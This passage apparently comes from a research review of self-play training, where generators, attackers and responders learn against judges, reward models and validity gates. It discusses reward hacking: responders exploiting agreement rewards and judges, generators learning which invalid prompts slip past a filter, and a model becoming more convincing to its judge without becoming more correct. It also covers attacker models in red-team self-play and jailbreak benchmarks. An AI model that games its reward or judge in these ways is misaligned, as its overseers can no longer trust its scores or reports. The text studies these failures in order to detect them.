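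They also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and the agreement reward in use, the model collapsed sooner when the generator's reward was grounded. They suggest that a grounded generator writes cleaner programs, so the responder's answers converge more easily. This finding is less secure than the others because it concerns only the speed of collapse in Python, and in the tiny language the ungrounded generator led to the lower final score.

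### How much a filter can let through

Using the agreement reward and the ungrounded generator, Pu and colleagues then had the gate admit a random share of the failed tasks. Admitting 5% of them widened the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks from 16 to 44 points, but accuracy on new tasks barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy on new tasks was still 65.1% when the gate admitted 20% of failed tasks, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even at 40%, an average across more kinds of task was slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

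The share of bad tasks in the training set depends on how many bad tasks the generator produces, as well as on the fraction of them that get through. If half of the generator's tasks are bad and 5% of those get through, about 5% of the admitted tasks are bad. If nine tenths are bad and the same fraction gets through, that share rises to 31%.

The safe leak rate is also uncertain. When Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict gate. The same leak did almost no harm when present from the start, so results may vary considerably between runs.

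Even with a strict gate, the model's progress stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the generator's outputs entered the training set. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Preference training has no program to run

Like the agreement reward, a reward model scores a response without access to a correct answer. But it is trained on human preferences, so a responder can't earn full reward just by repeating itself. Ambiguity also matters less in preference training, where a prompt such as a request for a poem can have many good answers.

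The larger difference is in how invalid prompts are filtered out. No program can establish whether a request for advice is answerable, so another model usually has to judge. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen and colleagues have the judge rate each question from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for unsolvable or contradictory questions and 8 to 10 for clear ones. Such a filter will make mistakes, and these may do more harm than the invalid prompts that Pu and colleagues let through at random, because the generator can learn which invalid prompts the judge tends to accept.

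Simple rules are harder to exploit but catch fewer invalid prompts. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a generator to write questions for a responder that can search for information. It discards questions that are empty or very short, that contain their own answer, or that the generator wrote without searching. It then checks the rest against retrieved documents.

*KnowRL* (2025), a method for teaching a model which tasks it can do, bases its reward on agreement. The model learned that certain keywords and phrasings made agreement more likely, so it wrote tasks that were too simple or needlessly complicated. *KnowRL* then added filters, including one that discards text to which the base model assigns low probability. This filter removes garbled prompts but can miss fluent questions that are unanswerable.

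A generator can exploit its reward even without a judge. G-Zero uses a length penalty because, as Huang, Liu and colleagues explain, a very wordy hint could raise the generator's reward without being useful.

Filtering out every unanswerable prompt may also be a mistake. People ask chatbots for things like their grandmother's bread recipe, and the right response is to say what information is missing. A responder that never trains on such prompts may not learn to do that. These prompts are harmful mainly when the judge rewards a confident, made-up answer.

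### Rewrites that change the task

Self-RedTeam's faithfulness bonus checks only whether a rewrite keeps the seed's label. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker alone against a frozen defender, its faithfulness fell to about 60% while its attacks kept succeeding. If this figure measures the same thing as the bonus, it is close to the 50% or so expected from an attacker that ignored its seeds, since half of the seeds are harmful.

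The payoffs help explain the fall. With $h$ and $f$ as the amounts at stake for harm and refusal, the attacker can earn up to $h+f$ on a harmful prompt but only $|h-f|$ on a benign one. Complete failure costs $h+f$ on either. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on both kinds of prompt and fails completely otherwise. If the bonus for faithfulness and the penalty for drift are both $b$, turning a benign seed into a harmful prompt pays when

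$$p\,\min(h,f) > b.$$

$p$ can stay high when the defender is frozen, but a defender that learns will lower it, which makes faithful rewriting more attractive. This fits the contrast Liu and colleagues draw between an attacker trained alone and one trained in self-play.

AdvGame instead uses faithfulness as a gate, so a more successful attack can't make up for drift. GPT-Red's validity checks are similarly strict, but the Guide in SGS only lowers the reward for a poor problem.

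The instructions to AdvGame's attacker also define faithfulness more precisely than a label does. If the seed is harmful, an answer to the rewrite must also answer the seed. If the seed is benign, an answer to the seed must also answer the rewrite. The attacker can therefore add to a harmful request, but it can't add a harmful request to a benign one. The gate still depends on a model to recognize drift, and nobody has compared it with the bonus in the same game.

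### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

Paulus and colleagues tested how much AdvGame's results depend on having the judge compare two responses side by side. In the other setup, the same judge scored each response separately, and the higher score won. The results are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Judge | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard |
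|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both responses | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Scores each separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |

Separate scoring made the defender less safe and less useful, even though validation rewards were higher for both attacker and defender. The rewards aren't comparable between runs because each run used a different type of judging.

Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit, but they may just be less precise. Two responses that both score 8 are tied, even if a side-by-side comparison might show that one of them leaks a useful detail. Scoring both runs with a third judge throughout training would help distinguish these explanations.

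A 7-billion-parameter judge also gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one, which Paulus and colleagues again see as a possible sign of exploitation. With GRPO, comparing pairs of answers improved safety but made the model less useful, so they scored answers separately for their main GRPO results. Comparing pairs also can't fix a bad prompt, since the judge still has to pick a winner between two answers to an unanswerable question.

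### Checking the gains with other judges

If a responder has learned to exploit its training judge, its gains should shrink when another judge scores it. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains persist under other judges.

When WildGuard scored a model trained with Qwen3Guard as the judge, that model did better than the WildGuard-trained model on eight of eleven measures and tied on one. This suggests that the original gains did not come from exploiting WildGuard, because exploitation should have given the advantage to the model trained on WildGuard's verdicts.

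Attack success also fell under automated attacks, where a HarmBench classifier or GPT-4o scored the results. Liu and colleagues also report gains on four benchmarks with predefined labels. This evidence is weaker because the labels describe the prompts, so a classifier still has to determine whether each response is harmful or a refusal. The ordinary Llama model also did slightly worse on one of the four, StrongREJECT.

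The result on DAN, another of the four, depends on the choice of judge. When Paulus and colleagues and *MAGIC* re-tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with other judges, its gain on DAN almost disappeared, but its gain on WildJailbreak held up.

Agreement between judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The setup suppressed written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. A separate panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

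These were responses to fixed questions, but the result has a consequence for prompt generators. Let $a$ be the responder's accuracy, and let the judge accept a share $q$ of wrong answers and reject a share $m$ of correct ones. The judge then overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,q - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The possible overstatement grows as accuracy falls. When Zhou allowed written reasoning, accuracy was 76% to 88% and the overstatement was only 9 to 13 points. A generator that makes the responder fail half the time therefore creates much more opportunity to exploit the judge than a list of easy prompts does.

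Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the responder's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works when a question has one answer to compare. For a wedding toast, the nearest equivalent might be for the judge to write the grading criteria before reading the responses, but Zhou didn't test that.

### Prompts the reward model has never seen

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that eva's fixed reward model will have to score responses to unfamiliar prompts, and that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or teach the responder to make things up. Because eva favors prompts with wide gaps between response scores, prompts whose responses the reward model misjudges can also multiply from round to round.

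Suppose the judge makes serious errors on 2% of prompts, and those errors make the gap three times as wide as usual. Those prompts would make up 6% of the first draw. If every rewrite inherited the problem, their share would reach 16% after a second draw and 36% after a third. Eva keeps some original prompts in each new set, which would slow this growth.

Training on these prompts can also hide the problem. If the judge consistently prefers invented recipes, the responder learns to invent one every time, all its answers score well, and the gap closes. Eva then draws other prompts. A shrinking gap can therefore mean either that the responder has improved or that it has learned to always give the answers the judge wrongly prefers.

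A validity filter or faithfulness check wouldn't catch this error, because a clear and faithful prompt can still produce it. A second judge would catch it only if it didn't make the same mistake. Retraining the judge addresses the cause but requires reliable new preferences. J-Zero builds its own preference pairs to retrain its judge, though many of its early labels were wrong.

People could instead compare responses to a small sample of each round's prompts, paying extra attention to those with the widest gaps. The sample should also include prompts whose gap has recently closed, since a fully learned mistake would appear there. If the judge agreed with people less often from one round to the next, the developer would know to retrain it before generating more prompts.
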